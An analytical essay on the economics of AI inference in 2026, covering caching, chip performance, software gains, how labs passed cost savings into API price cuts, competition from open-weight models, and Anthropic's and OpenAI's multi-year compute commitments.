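Reusing stored results, which labs bill as cached input, saves the most work when agents are the users. When the results for 95% of a prompt are already stored, about a twentieth of the prefill work remains. But stored results take up a lot of memory. In Epoch AI's example, the results for an 8,000-token prompt take up about 280 megabytes, so a history of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A busy machine runs out of fast memory, discards some customers' results and has to recalculate them.

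In November 2026, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested a shared flash drive as a remedy for repeated calculations, according to Nexithon Technologies. They ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight Nvidia B300 chips for eight hours in each configuration, with 512 coding sessions active at a time. When the machine stored results only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding the shared drive raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%.

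That is a very large gain on unchanged chips, but the added storage costs money. If it raised the hourly cost by 20%, the cost per token would still fall about threefold. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in the result. The test also put more sessions on the machine than its fast memory could handle well. A lab that already stores results this way, or runs fewer long sessions per machine, would gain less.

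Better scheduling produced a smaller improvement in another 2026 test. A system called TaiChi adjusts how it divides prefill and decode among chips. Its developers measured goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every response-time target. Nexithon Technologies reports that TaiChi achieved up to 40% higher goodput than the best existing arrangements. At the same hourly cost, a 40% gain would cut the cost of each successful request by 29%.

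Many of these improvements spread quickly because the software is public. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark that imitates agents' long coding sessions. By August, developers had used it to guide more than 70 improvements to vLLM, SGLang and other public programs that companies use to run models. Quilici and colleagues expect most of the improvements to carry over to commercial traffic. They test older chips such as Nvidia's H200 alongside the GB300. But engineers often tune software for a particular chip, so an improvement written for the newest chips may do less for older ones.

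### What new chips add

Arithmetic speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), is a poor guide to how well a chip runs inference, because decode depends mostly on memory. Companies have nonetheless often used it to compare AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that arithmetic speed had been doubling about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Comparing chips by FLOP/s would therefore have exaggerated how much better each new one was at decoding.

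More recent designs have reversed the error. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each type of chip can handle relative to a GB300.

According to Nexithon Technologies, the index counts one GB300 as roughly 25 H100s for work by agents, even though the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The links between chips account for some of the difference. GB300s in racks of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

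Memory size helps explain the rest. H100s usually come in groups of eight connected by fast links, and each group has 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 31 agent sessions of 128,000 tokens, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for the parameters and about 4,500 sessions, or more than 60 per chip. Real machines need some of this memory for other purposes, but the GB300 rack can still run much larger batches. With small batches, the H100s spend much of their time rereading parameters for only a few customers.

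Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a similar gap from a separate benchmark, in which the GB300 performed about 20 times as well as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia says the next step, to Vera Rubin, is just as large. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, puts the cost of Vera Rubin's tokens at up to 35 times below that of the GB300's. This is Nvidia's own measurement, and "up to" refers to the most favourable conditions. Since the output of a single system can vary 61-fold with the number of requests, a company can get a very large ratio by choosing a speed that the older machine can barely reach.

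The advantage is much smaller for other kinds of work. According to Amazon's 2026 guidance to its cloud customers, which Nexithon Technologies cites, the H200 produces about 9% more output than the H100 for about 17% more money, so its tokens would cost about 7% more. The L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip that looks better for many mid-sized models in Amazon's figures, produces tokens for about a fifth less than the H100.

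The hourly cost can also matter more than speed, and researchers quoted in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) say the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, although it led the benchmark by only 4%. Most of the advantage presumably comes from a lower cost per hour. The GB300 started producing output sooner.

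### How fast inference capacity is growing

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines Epoch AI's index with data on chip sales to estimate how much inference the industry's chips could do in total. Their capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. For each unit of arithmetic capacity, the chips could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

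This doesn't mean that tokens became 4.6 times cheaper to make, because capacity also grows when companies buy more chips. If a company doubles its capacity by renting a second identical machine, its cost per token stays the same.

Nexithon Technologies lists software among the causes of the extra growth. But the estimate combines a rating for each type of chip with the number sold, so the growth probably comes mostly from newer chips' memory and links. A company that added no chips during the year would have gained little or nothing by this measure, though any improvement in its software would be an additional gain.

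In May, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. That calculation covered arithmetic and memory bandwidth but didn't model the links between chips separately, which may be one reason the November figure is higher.

### How much of the price decline comes from software?

Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate of a threefold annual gain from better algorithms on open-weight models. Competition among hosts should keep the prices of these models fairly close to the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in those prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to algorithms.

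If algorithms account for a factor of three in the overall five- to tenfold decline, hardware and competition together account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for about half to two thirds of the decline.

Competition seems to have lowered prices in at least one part of the market. Prices dropped suddenly for closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on the PhD-level science questions, with no matching drop among open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that sellers cut their margins, which wouldn't lower anyone's costs, whichever chips they use.

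The threefold estimate may be too high for owners of older chips. Studies of hardware prices usually measure arithmetic per dollar. If the estimate's adjustment for hardware did the same, it counted gains from larger memories and faster links as progress in algorithms. The gap between the GB300's arithmetic speed and its rating for agents' work suggests that this error could be large, though fewer of the newest racks were in use during the study, which ended in October 2025.

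Gundlach and colleagues note that their estimate is similar to a finding by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. But if that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year. It also covers only energy, which is one part of a machine's hourly cost.

"Algorithms" here includes new models as well as faster ways of running old ones. When a small new model matches the score of a large old one, the price of reaching that score falls, but a lab saves money only if it has a small model that good, and it may have to spend heavily to train one. It can then run the new model on the chips it already rents and save money on those too.

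### Which gains reach older chips?

| Improvement | Effect | Can older chips use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models trained to match larger ones | Less arithmetic and less data to read | Yes, often very well |
| Models that activate some of their parameters | Less arithmetic | Partly, since all parameters still need memory |
| Lower-precision numbers | Less data to read and faster arithmetic | Partly, if the chip lacks the format |
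| Batching | More tokens from each reading of the parameters | Yes, until memory is full |
| Reuse of stored results | Less repeated prefill | Yes, sometimes with extra storage |
| Speculative decoding | Several tokens from each reading | Yes, while arithmetic units have time to spare |
| More memory, higher bandwidth and faster links | Larger batches and less waiting | No |

Owners of older chips can therefore use most of the improvements in models and software. Whether they are better off depends on how their competitors' costs change. Suppose a new chip costs $5 an hour and produces four times as many tokens as the $3 chip did originally, and that better software then doubles the output of both.

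| Chip | Hourly cost | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip, original software | $3 | 3.6 million | $0.83 |
| Older chip, better software | $3 | 7.2 million | $0.42 |
| New chip, original software | $5 | 14.4 million | $0.35 |
| New chip, better software | $5 | 28.8 million | $0.17 |

The software halves the older chip's cost per token, but its tokens still cost 2.4 times as much as the new chip's. If competition pushed the price of tokens down to the new chip's cost, the older chip would bring in $1.25 an hour with either version of the software. It would produce 3.6 million tokens an hour with the original software, sold at about $0.35 per million, or 7.2 million with the better software, sold at about $0.17 per million. A lab that owed $3 an hour for the chip would lose $1.75 an hour in both cases.

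Under these conditions, an improvement that everyone shares doesn't help the older chip catch up. If the new chip's output doubled, the older chip would need to produce 4.8 times its original output to cover its cost of $3 an hour. The older chip's owner benefits if the price stays above the new chip's cost, for example because there aren't enough new chips to serve all customers. If the price stayed at $0.83, the better software would double the older chip's revenue to $6 an hour.

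An improvement that works only on new chips can leave the owner of an older one worse off. Suppose the doubling comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the older chip can't do. The older chip still produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, but the new chip's cost falls to $0.17 per million tokens. At that price, the older chip brings in about $0.63 an hour, half as much as before.

A lab's chips can go from new to old during a single contract. Anthropic's five-year lease of Google's chips gives it new machines at the start, but it will still be paying for them several chip generations later.

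## Why do savings reach customers as lower prices?

When serving a request becomes cheaper, a lab can lower its price or keep the saving. Pass-through is the share of the saving that reaches customers. If the cost of a million tokens falls by 20 cents and the price falls by 10 cents, pass-through is 50%. The share depends mainly on how easily customers can buy something equally good elsewhere and whether the lab has spare machines.

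In 2026, labs passed on the largest share of their savings to customers of small, cheap models, which have many close substitutes. Labs could charge more for their most capable models, but a rival usually caught up within weeks.

### Pass-through in three kinds of market

Suppose two labs sell models that customers consider equally good, and both have idle machines. The older chip in the earlier example cost $3 an hour and produced 3.6 million tokens, or 83 cents per million. If $2.90 of the hourly cost is rent that the lab owes even when the machine is idle, and 10 cents is electricity, an extra million tokens costs the lab about 3 cents. Either lab would therefore sell at 20 cents rather than leave its machine idle, and the other would then sell at 15. They can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 3 cents, which leaves almost nothing for the rent. If the cost of serving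 an extra request then falls further, the same competition passes about 100% of the saving on to customers.

At such prices, labs would stop signing new leases, and a shortage of machines would eventually push prices up again. A lab that had already signed a five-year lease would still owe rent in the meantime.

A lab with no close rival keeps part of the saving. Suppose it can sell more only by charging less, along a straight line:

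price = 10 − quantity

If each unit costs c to serve, the lab has (10 − quantity − c) × quantity left for its fixed bills. That amount is largest when the lab sells (10 − c) ÷ 2 units at a price of (10 + c) ÷ 2. With a unit cost of 4, the lab sells 3 units at a price of 7 and has 9 left. If the unit cost falls to 2, it sells 4 units at a price of 6 and has 16 left. The price falls by 1 when the unit cost falls by 2, so customers receive half the saving.

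The figure of one half depends on demand following a straight line. If customers instead bought about 2% more for every 1% price cut, the most profitable price would always be twice the unit cost. A fall in unit cost from 4 to 2 would then lower the price from 8 to 4, which is double the saving, and the lab would have twice as much left to cover its fixed costs. A large price cut therefore doesn't prove that a lab faces strong competition or that the cut has hurt it.

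A lab whose machines are all busy sets its price by what customers will pay for its limited output. With the same straight-line demand, a lab that can serve only 2 units charges 8. If its unit cost falls from 4 to 2 but its capacity stays the same, it still charges 8 and keeps the whole saving. If the improvement also doubles the machines' output, the lab lowers its price to 6 to sell all 4 units.

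| Market | Price when unit cost is 4 | Price when unit cost is 2 | Left for fixed bills, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable sellers with idle machines | 4 | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| One seller with spare capacity | 7 | 6 | 9 and 16 |
| One seller with full machines, same output | 8 | 8 | 8 and 12 |
| One seller with full machines, output doubles | 8 | 6 | 8 and 16 |

Running at full capacity can also protect competing labs from price cuts, because a lab that undercuts its rivals gains little if it can't serve the customers it attracts.

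### Price cuts on cheap models

The table shows how some list prices changed in 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | When the price applied | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | At launch | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | From 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | From 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At launch | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | From 22 September | $2.00 | $10.00 |
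| Claude Opus 5 | At launch in July | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | From 22 September | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Until 30 November | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | From 1 December | $4.00 | $20.00 |

OpenAI made its steepest cuts to the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model launched at $1 for input and $6 for output, according to the announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI cut both prices by 80% on 30 July, three weeks after introducing the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

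In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI says it is passing efficiency gains "on to customers", but the gains it quantifies are much smaller than its price cut for Luna. Rewriting low-level software helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna and compounded, its cost would have fallen by about 30%. Unless OpenAI launched Luna below cost, that saving accounts for at most 30 cents of the 80-cent cut in the input price.

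OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, but it already had most of them when it set the launch price. The rest of the cut therefore probably came out of OpenAI's margin.

Competition is a likely reason. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, pointed out in September that Luna now cost less than some of those models, according to Roytburg. Two weeks later OpenAI halved the input price again with GPT-6 Luna. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output at its cheapest, slightly more than GPT-6 Luna.

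Other labs also lowered the prices of their cheaper models or dropped planned increases. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory $2 per million input tokens and planned to charge $3 from September. On 10 August it cancelled the increase, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash at $1.50 in July and halved the price within weeks. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* describes the lower price as introductory, with the price due to return to $1.50 on 1 January 2027. Google may drop that increase, as Anthropic did.

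### Price cuts on more capable models

In July, OpenAI left the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged. Its most expensive GPT-5.6 model had cost five times as much as Luna, its cheapest, and PYMNTS calculated that it cost 25 times as much after OpenAI cut Luna's price. OpenAI appeared able to keep the savings on Sol, which had fewer substitutes.

OpenAI didn't keep the savings for long. By September it was selling GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional $4 for input and $20 for output. It then priced GPT-6 Sol at half that, less than eight weeks after the July announcement, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). OpenAI attributed the new prices to better inference and caching, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). By then Sol had become a mid-priced model, below the new flagship GPT-6 Astra.

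The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the September announcement 90 minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI can't have developed two models and set their prices in 90 minutes, so the timing doesn't show that it was reacting to Opus 5.5's price. Still, both labs offered customers more for less on the same day.

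Anthropic's pricing of Opus 5.5 is stronger evidence of competition. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the model performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 was a few weeks old and cost $10 for input and $50 for output, two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic was therefore giving customers a reason to stop paying for its most expensive model.

A lab without close rivals would have little reason to undercut its own model so soon. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 19 days earlier, at the same list price as Fable 5.1. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the two models tied on an overall intelligence test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while Astra cost 60% less per task. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5.5来了！性能赶超Fable，成本低至40%* (2026), Reuters had reported that Anthropic was considering an early release because Astra was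 winning back business customers. Anthropic could lose revenue from Fable either to its own cheaper model or to OpenAI's.

Opus 5.5 may also be cheaper to run than Fable 5.1, so the price gap doesn't show how much margin Anthropic gave up. Customers pay less whether the gap comes from lower costs, a smaller margin or both.

Some of the cuts don't appear in the headline prices. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input price of $10 per million tokens, but Anthropic says a million cached tokens now cost $0.25, while its *Pricing* lists $1 for Fable 5. The agent's request in the earlier example, with 80,000 cached tokens, 5,400 new ones and 800 tokens of output, falls in price from about 17 cents to 11, which is a large discount for the customers whose use is growing fastest.

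Google's launch price for Gemini 4 Argon in October was lower still, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, 虎嗅网 reports. This was a temporary promotion in which Google Cloud gave customers half of their spending back as credits until 30 November. The standard price from 1 December is twice the launch price, the same as Opus 5.5's and 60% below Astra's.

### Busy machines

Some sellers also charge more when their machines are busy. In the prices Franzen collected, DeepSeek charges twice as much for the same models at peak hours as at other times. Its cost per token doesn't double at those hours, but the higher price encourages customers who can wait to come back when machines are free.

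OpenAI says its Fast mode delivers GPT-5.6 Sol's answers up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. It also says it needs more compute to meet demand. Chip rents rose during 2026, which likewise suggests that chips were scarce.

A shortage of machines gives labs a reason to keep prices high, but they may have cut the prices of small models to free capacity for expensive ones. OpenAI recommends using Sol to plan a programming job and Luna to carry out well-specified parts of it. If a customer moves half of a job from Sol to Luna, OpenAI receives less for that job but can use the freed machines to serve another customer who needs Sol. The Luna price cut may therefore reduce OpenAI's revenue by less than the size of the cut suggests.

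Not all savings show up as lower prices. In July, OpenAI kept the fees for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex unchanged but reduced the credits that each Terra or Luna request uses, so subscribers got more use for the same fee.

### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models have the greatest potential to push prices down because their hosts have no training costs to recover. They also perform close to the best closed models. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on benchmark scores.

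By September, only 6.4% of the American businesses on Ramp's platform that spent anything on AI used open-weight models. Ramp thinks the true share is probably lower, because it counted every business that used a routing platform as a user of open-weight models, and those platforms also sell closed models.

Open-weight models can limit a lab's prices without winning many of its customers. If OpenAI cuts Luna's price enough to keep customers from leaving, they stay but pay less. A low rate of switching is therefore consistent with strong competition. It could also mean that businesses distrust Chinese models or don't want the work of changing supplier, in which case labs have more freedom to set prices.

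The pressure seems weaker for more capable models. In Franzen's September comparison, Kimi K3 cost $3 for input and $15 for output, 50% more than GPT-6 Sol and only 25% less than Opus 5.5. A customer who wanted close to the best performance could not save much by buying Kimi K3 from its developer, though other hosts could charge less.

### How quickly spending moves

Customers can also switch between closed models. On OpenRouter, where changing models takes little effort, estimates that 虎嗅网 cites show large movements in spending within three months:

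| Model | Share of estimated spending on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, about two weeks after launch in September | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fourth week after launch | 33.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the week to 3 December | 5.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for about as long as GPT-6 Astra had been when it reached 23.9%. OpenAI had released a better model, but its rivals had improved too. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and Google had returned to the frontier with Gemini 4.

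The largest companies probably move more slowly, but the weak reception of GPT-6.2 seems to have affected OpenAI's wider business. 虎嗅网 reported that people familiar with the company partly blamed that reception for two months of flat revenue.

These movements don't mean customers choose purely by price. Opus 5.5 took a third of spending at $4 and $20, even though GPT-6 Sol cost half as much. The figures suggest that many customers will pay for the best model but have little loyalty to the lab that makes it.

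### What customers pay extra for

The strongest evidence of pricing power is what Anthropic's business customers pay. According to Roytburg, Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI on Ramp's platform all year. Anthropic's average price had stayed at or above roughly 90 cents since June, while OpenAI's had fallen to 48 cents by early September.

Anthropic charged more than OpenAI, but in August Ramp found that 43.8% of American businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, and that Anthropic's share was growing faster. If their products were interchangeable, Anthropic should have been losing customers.

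The averages exaggerate the difference if Anthropic's customers choose larger models or cache fewer tokens. OpenAI's share of tokens was also growing. Kharazian of Ramp told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its edge "is wearing down". He thought businesses would pay high prices, but that they compared each model with the other available models, and the mid-priced ones were also very good.

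The best models also have higher list prices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* ranks Opus 5.5 first among 212 models on its intelligence index. Opus 5.5 costs twice the median price of comparable models for both input and output. At its highest effort setting, it also generated 260 million tokens during the tests, while the median was 88 million. A customer running the same tests would therefore have paid about six times as much for output as with a model of median price and token use.

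Anthropic has also added more expensive models to its range. An older version of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.1, its top model in September 2025, at $15 for input and $75 for output. Opus prices later fell to $5 and $25. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 at twice those prices. Anthropic's published cache prices imply that by November the input price of its successor, Fable 5.2, was $8. A lab can charge more when it has a clearly better model to sell, but competition then starts to lower prices again.

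### How long a lead lasts

The value of a better model depends on how much more the lab can charge and for how long. Suppose a lab sells 100 trillion tokens a week at a price 50 cents per million higher than the nearest substitute's. The premium brings in $50 million a week, so the lab collects about $136 million if a rival matches the model after 19 days and about $650 million if the lead lasts three months. The lab needs this money to help pay for training, and cheaper inference doesn't extend the lead.

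Labs' leads over one another were short in 2026. Anthropic answered GPT-6 Astra with Opus 5.5 in 19 days, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon three weeks after that. A lab can also end the premium on its current model by releasing the next one. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* described Opus 5 as a response to cheaper competitors. Opus 5 approached Fable 5's performance at half the price, less than two months after Fable 5 launched.

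A lab may keep its price premium after one rival catches up, because two or three labs with similar models may not cut prices as far as they could, especially if their machines are busy. When an open-weight model catches up, any number of hosts can sell it, and the price of that level of performance can fall close to the cost of running the model. A three-month lead over open-weight models gives closed labs some time before that happens. The lead may be longer on difficult work than on benchmarks, since customers care about reliability and other qualities that test scores don't fully capture.

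### Integration and long contracts

Labs try to keep customers even after rivals' models catch up. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that they can do this by becoming part of how a customer's company works. The draft lists months of engineering, security certification, staff training and prompts written for a particular model among the things that make it hard to leave. It compares this with Google search, where default settings kept most users from switching even though switching took one click.

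Switching costs protect a lab from small price differences better than from large ones. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, and replacing it would cost $200,000. Switching to a rival that is 10% cheaper would save $100,000 a year, so the company would recover the cost in two years. If the rival charged half the price, the company would recover it in about five months.

Caching discourages companies from switching models in the middle of a task. When an agent continues with Opus 5.5, rereading 80,000 stored tokens costs 1.6 cents. Moving the same history to GPT-6 Sol costs 16 cents for the first step, even though Sol's list price is half of Opus's, because OpenAI has to process all the text from scratch. Once the task is finished, a company can start the next one with either model.

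The draft dates from October 2025 and assumes that progress in model capabilities was levelling off. Models have since improved a great deal, which gives customers more reason to switch. Tools that offer several labs' models also make switching easier. 虎嗅网 reports that on 2 December OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to one such tool, the programming assistant Grok Build. Integration in that case protects the tool's owner, while the labs that supply the models still have to compete for each request.

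Anthropic cuts prices for businesses that promise a minimum spend, but the contracts protect its revenue if prices fall again. Suppose a customer promises to spend $10 million. At $2 per million tokens, it receives 5 trillion tokens. If the price falls to $1, the lab still collects $10 million but has to produce 10 trillion tokens.

This protection lasts only until the contract ends. A customer who needs no more than the original 5 trillion tokens can then renew for $5 million, or ask another lab for a better price.

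## What have the labs promised to pay, and who bears the loss if they cannot?

The minimum-spend contracts Anthropic offers customers are small beside those it has signed with suppliers. Anthropic described the supplier contracts in its 26 October 2026 prospectus and updated the figures twice in November. By the second update, its commitments totalled $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 would average about $117 billion a year.

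Half of the total is rent on leases that had not started by the end of September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Most of the other half is cloud contracts. The table combines terms from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
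|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in early 2027 |
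| Google and others, for Google-designed chips | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. For example, if it used only $80 billion of Amazon's capacity by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion and receive nothing for it.

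The three minimums average about $34 billion a year over the length of the contracts. SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, will charge more than all three combined, about $3.1 billion a month or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026.

### Why the published totals differ

Reports of what Anthropic owes range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the differences come from what each total includes and which version of the filing it uses.

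| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts with various providers, plus the Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts at face value, without data-centre leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion, plus deals to lease chips |
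| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's second update | Purchases and leases of every kind, including some signed after September |

Even the lowest total, $475 billion, mixes minimums with a maximum. Kahn attributes $389.9 billion of it to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That equals the three cloud companies' minimums in the October prospectus, when Google's was still $114.5 billion, plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which Anthropic may never have to pay.

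Kahn's higher figure seems to add the top estimate for the Google-designed chips, $150 billion, and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct. Under that plan, partners run data centres for Anthropic and lease it the machines for five years. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports the rent but leaves it out of her total. The $58 billion gap between her $417 billion and Kahn's $475 billion remains unexplained.

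Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn's $475 billion plus the $321 billion of unstarted leases in the October prospectus comes to almost the same figure, so Mowshowitz may have counted the leases more fully than Kahn did.

The commitments also grew. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters story, described a confidential draft prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. Leases that had not yet started rose from $321 billion in the October prospectus to $451 billion in the November update, whose figures were three months more recent. AIStockWire calculated that Anthropic had signed or amended $245 billion of contracts since June.

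### How much could Anthropic cancel?

Anthropic's first update, on 2 November, classified $895.4 billion of commitments by how firm they were. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of this could be terminated or depended on a condition, such as the supplier raising money or obtaining a permit. That leaves 76% as firm. AIStockWire classifies 66% of its smaller total as non-cancellable and another 32% as partly cancellable.

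The 76% may overstate the share of its commitments that Anthropic must pay. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments by September 2027, and SpaceX will soon charge more than that every two months. The SpaceX contracts therefore seem to be mostly outside the conditional group, even though Anthropic can end them. If Anthropic counted all of SpaceX's fees as firm, giving notice at the first opportunity would let it avoid about two years of payments at $3.1 billion a month, or about $74 billion, and the firm share would fall to 68%.

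The conditions on the $213.8 billion mostly concern the suppliers, so they give Anthropic little protection if its customers leave. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the neocloud Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for securing a data-centre lease, the analyst Patience wrote on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Up to $44.6 billion with another neocloud, Nscale, depends on money that Nscale has yet to raise. Weak demand for Claude would not by itself release Anthropic from either contract.

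### SpaceX and the price of flexibility

The SpaceX contracts are the main exception. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a deal that either side could end on 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had more than doubled the monthly fee. Either side can now give notice only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could leave one contract by early April and the other by the end of May.

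SpaceX could also give notice, for instance if another customer offered more for the machines. Anthropic would then have 90 days to replace capacity that had been costing it $3.1 billion a month.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors notes that one customer, reportedly Anthropic, paid SpaceX about the same amount in that quarter, and expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Doing so would lower its costs but leave it with fewer contracts it could exit in a downturn.

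### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have to piece together its commitments from its suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts:

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |
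| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Partly |

The Amazon figure is $138 billion, which is the $248 billion AIStockWire gives for both labs minus Anthropic's $110 billion. Cancellation terms are missing for 94% of the total, so nobody outside these companies can say how much OpenAI would owe if it needed less computing.

The reported total of about $750 billion is what OpenAI expected in July to spend on computing by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. OpenAI can change a spending plan on its own, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract unless the contract already lets it leave.

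OpenAI has changed its spending plans more than once. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put spending from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warns that the two figures may not be comparable, because the July figure includes infrastructure as well as computing.

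The clearest renegotiation of 2026 concerned OpenAI's funding rather than its bills. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but in early 2026 it replaced this with a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI doesn't have to repay that money, and as a shareholder Nvidia would be among the last to recover anything if OpenAI failed. But OpenAI lost the prospect of another $70 billion, which it must find elsewhere if its plans still depend on it.

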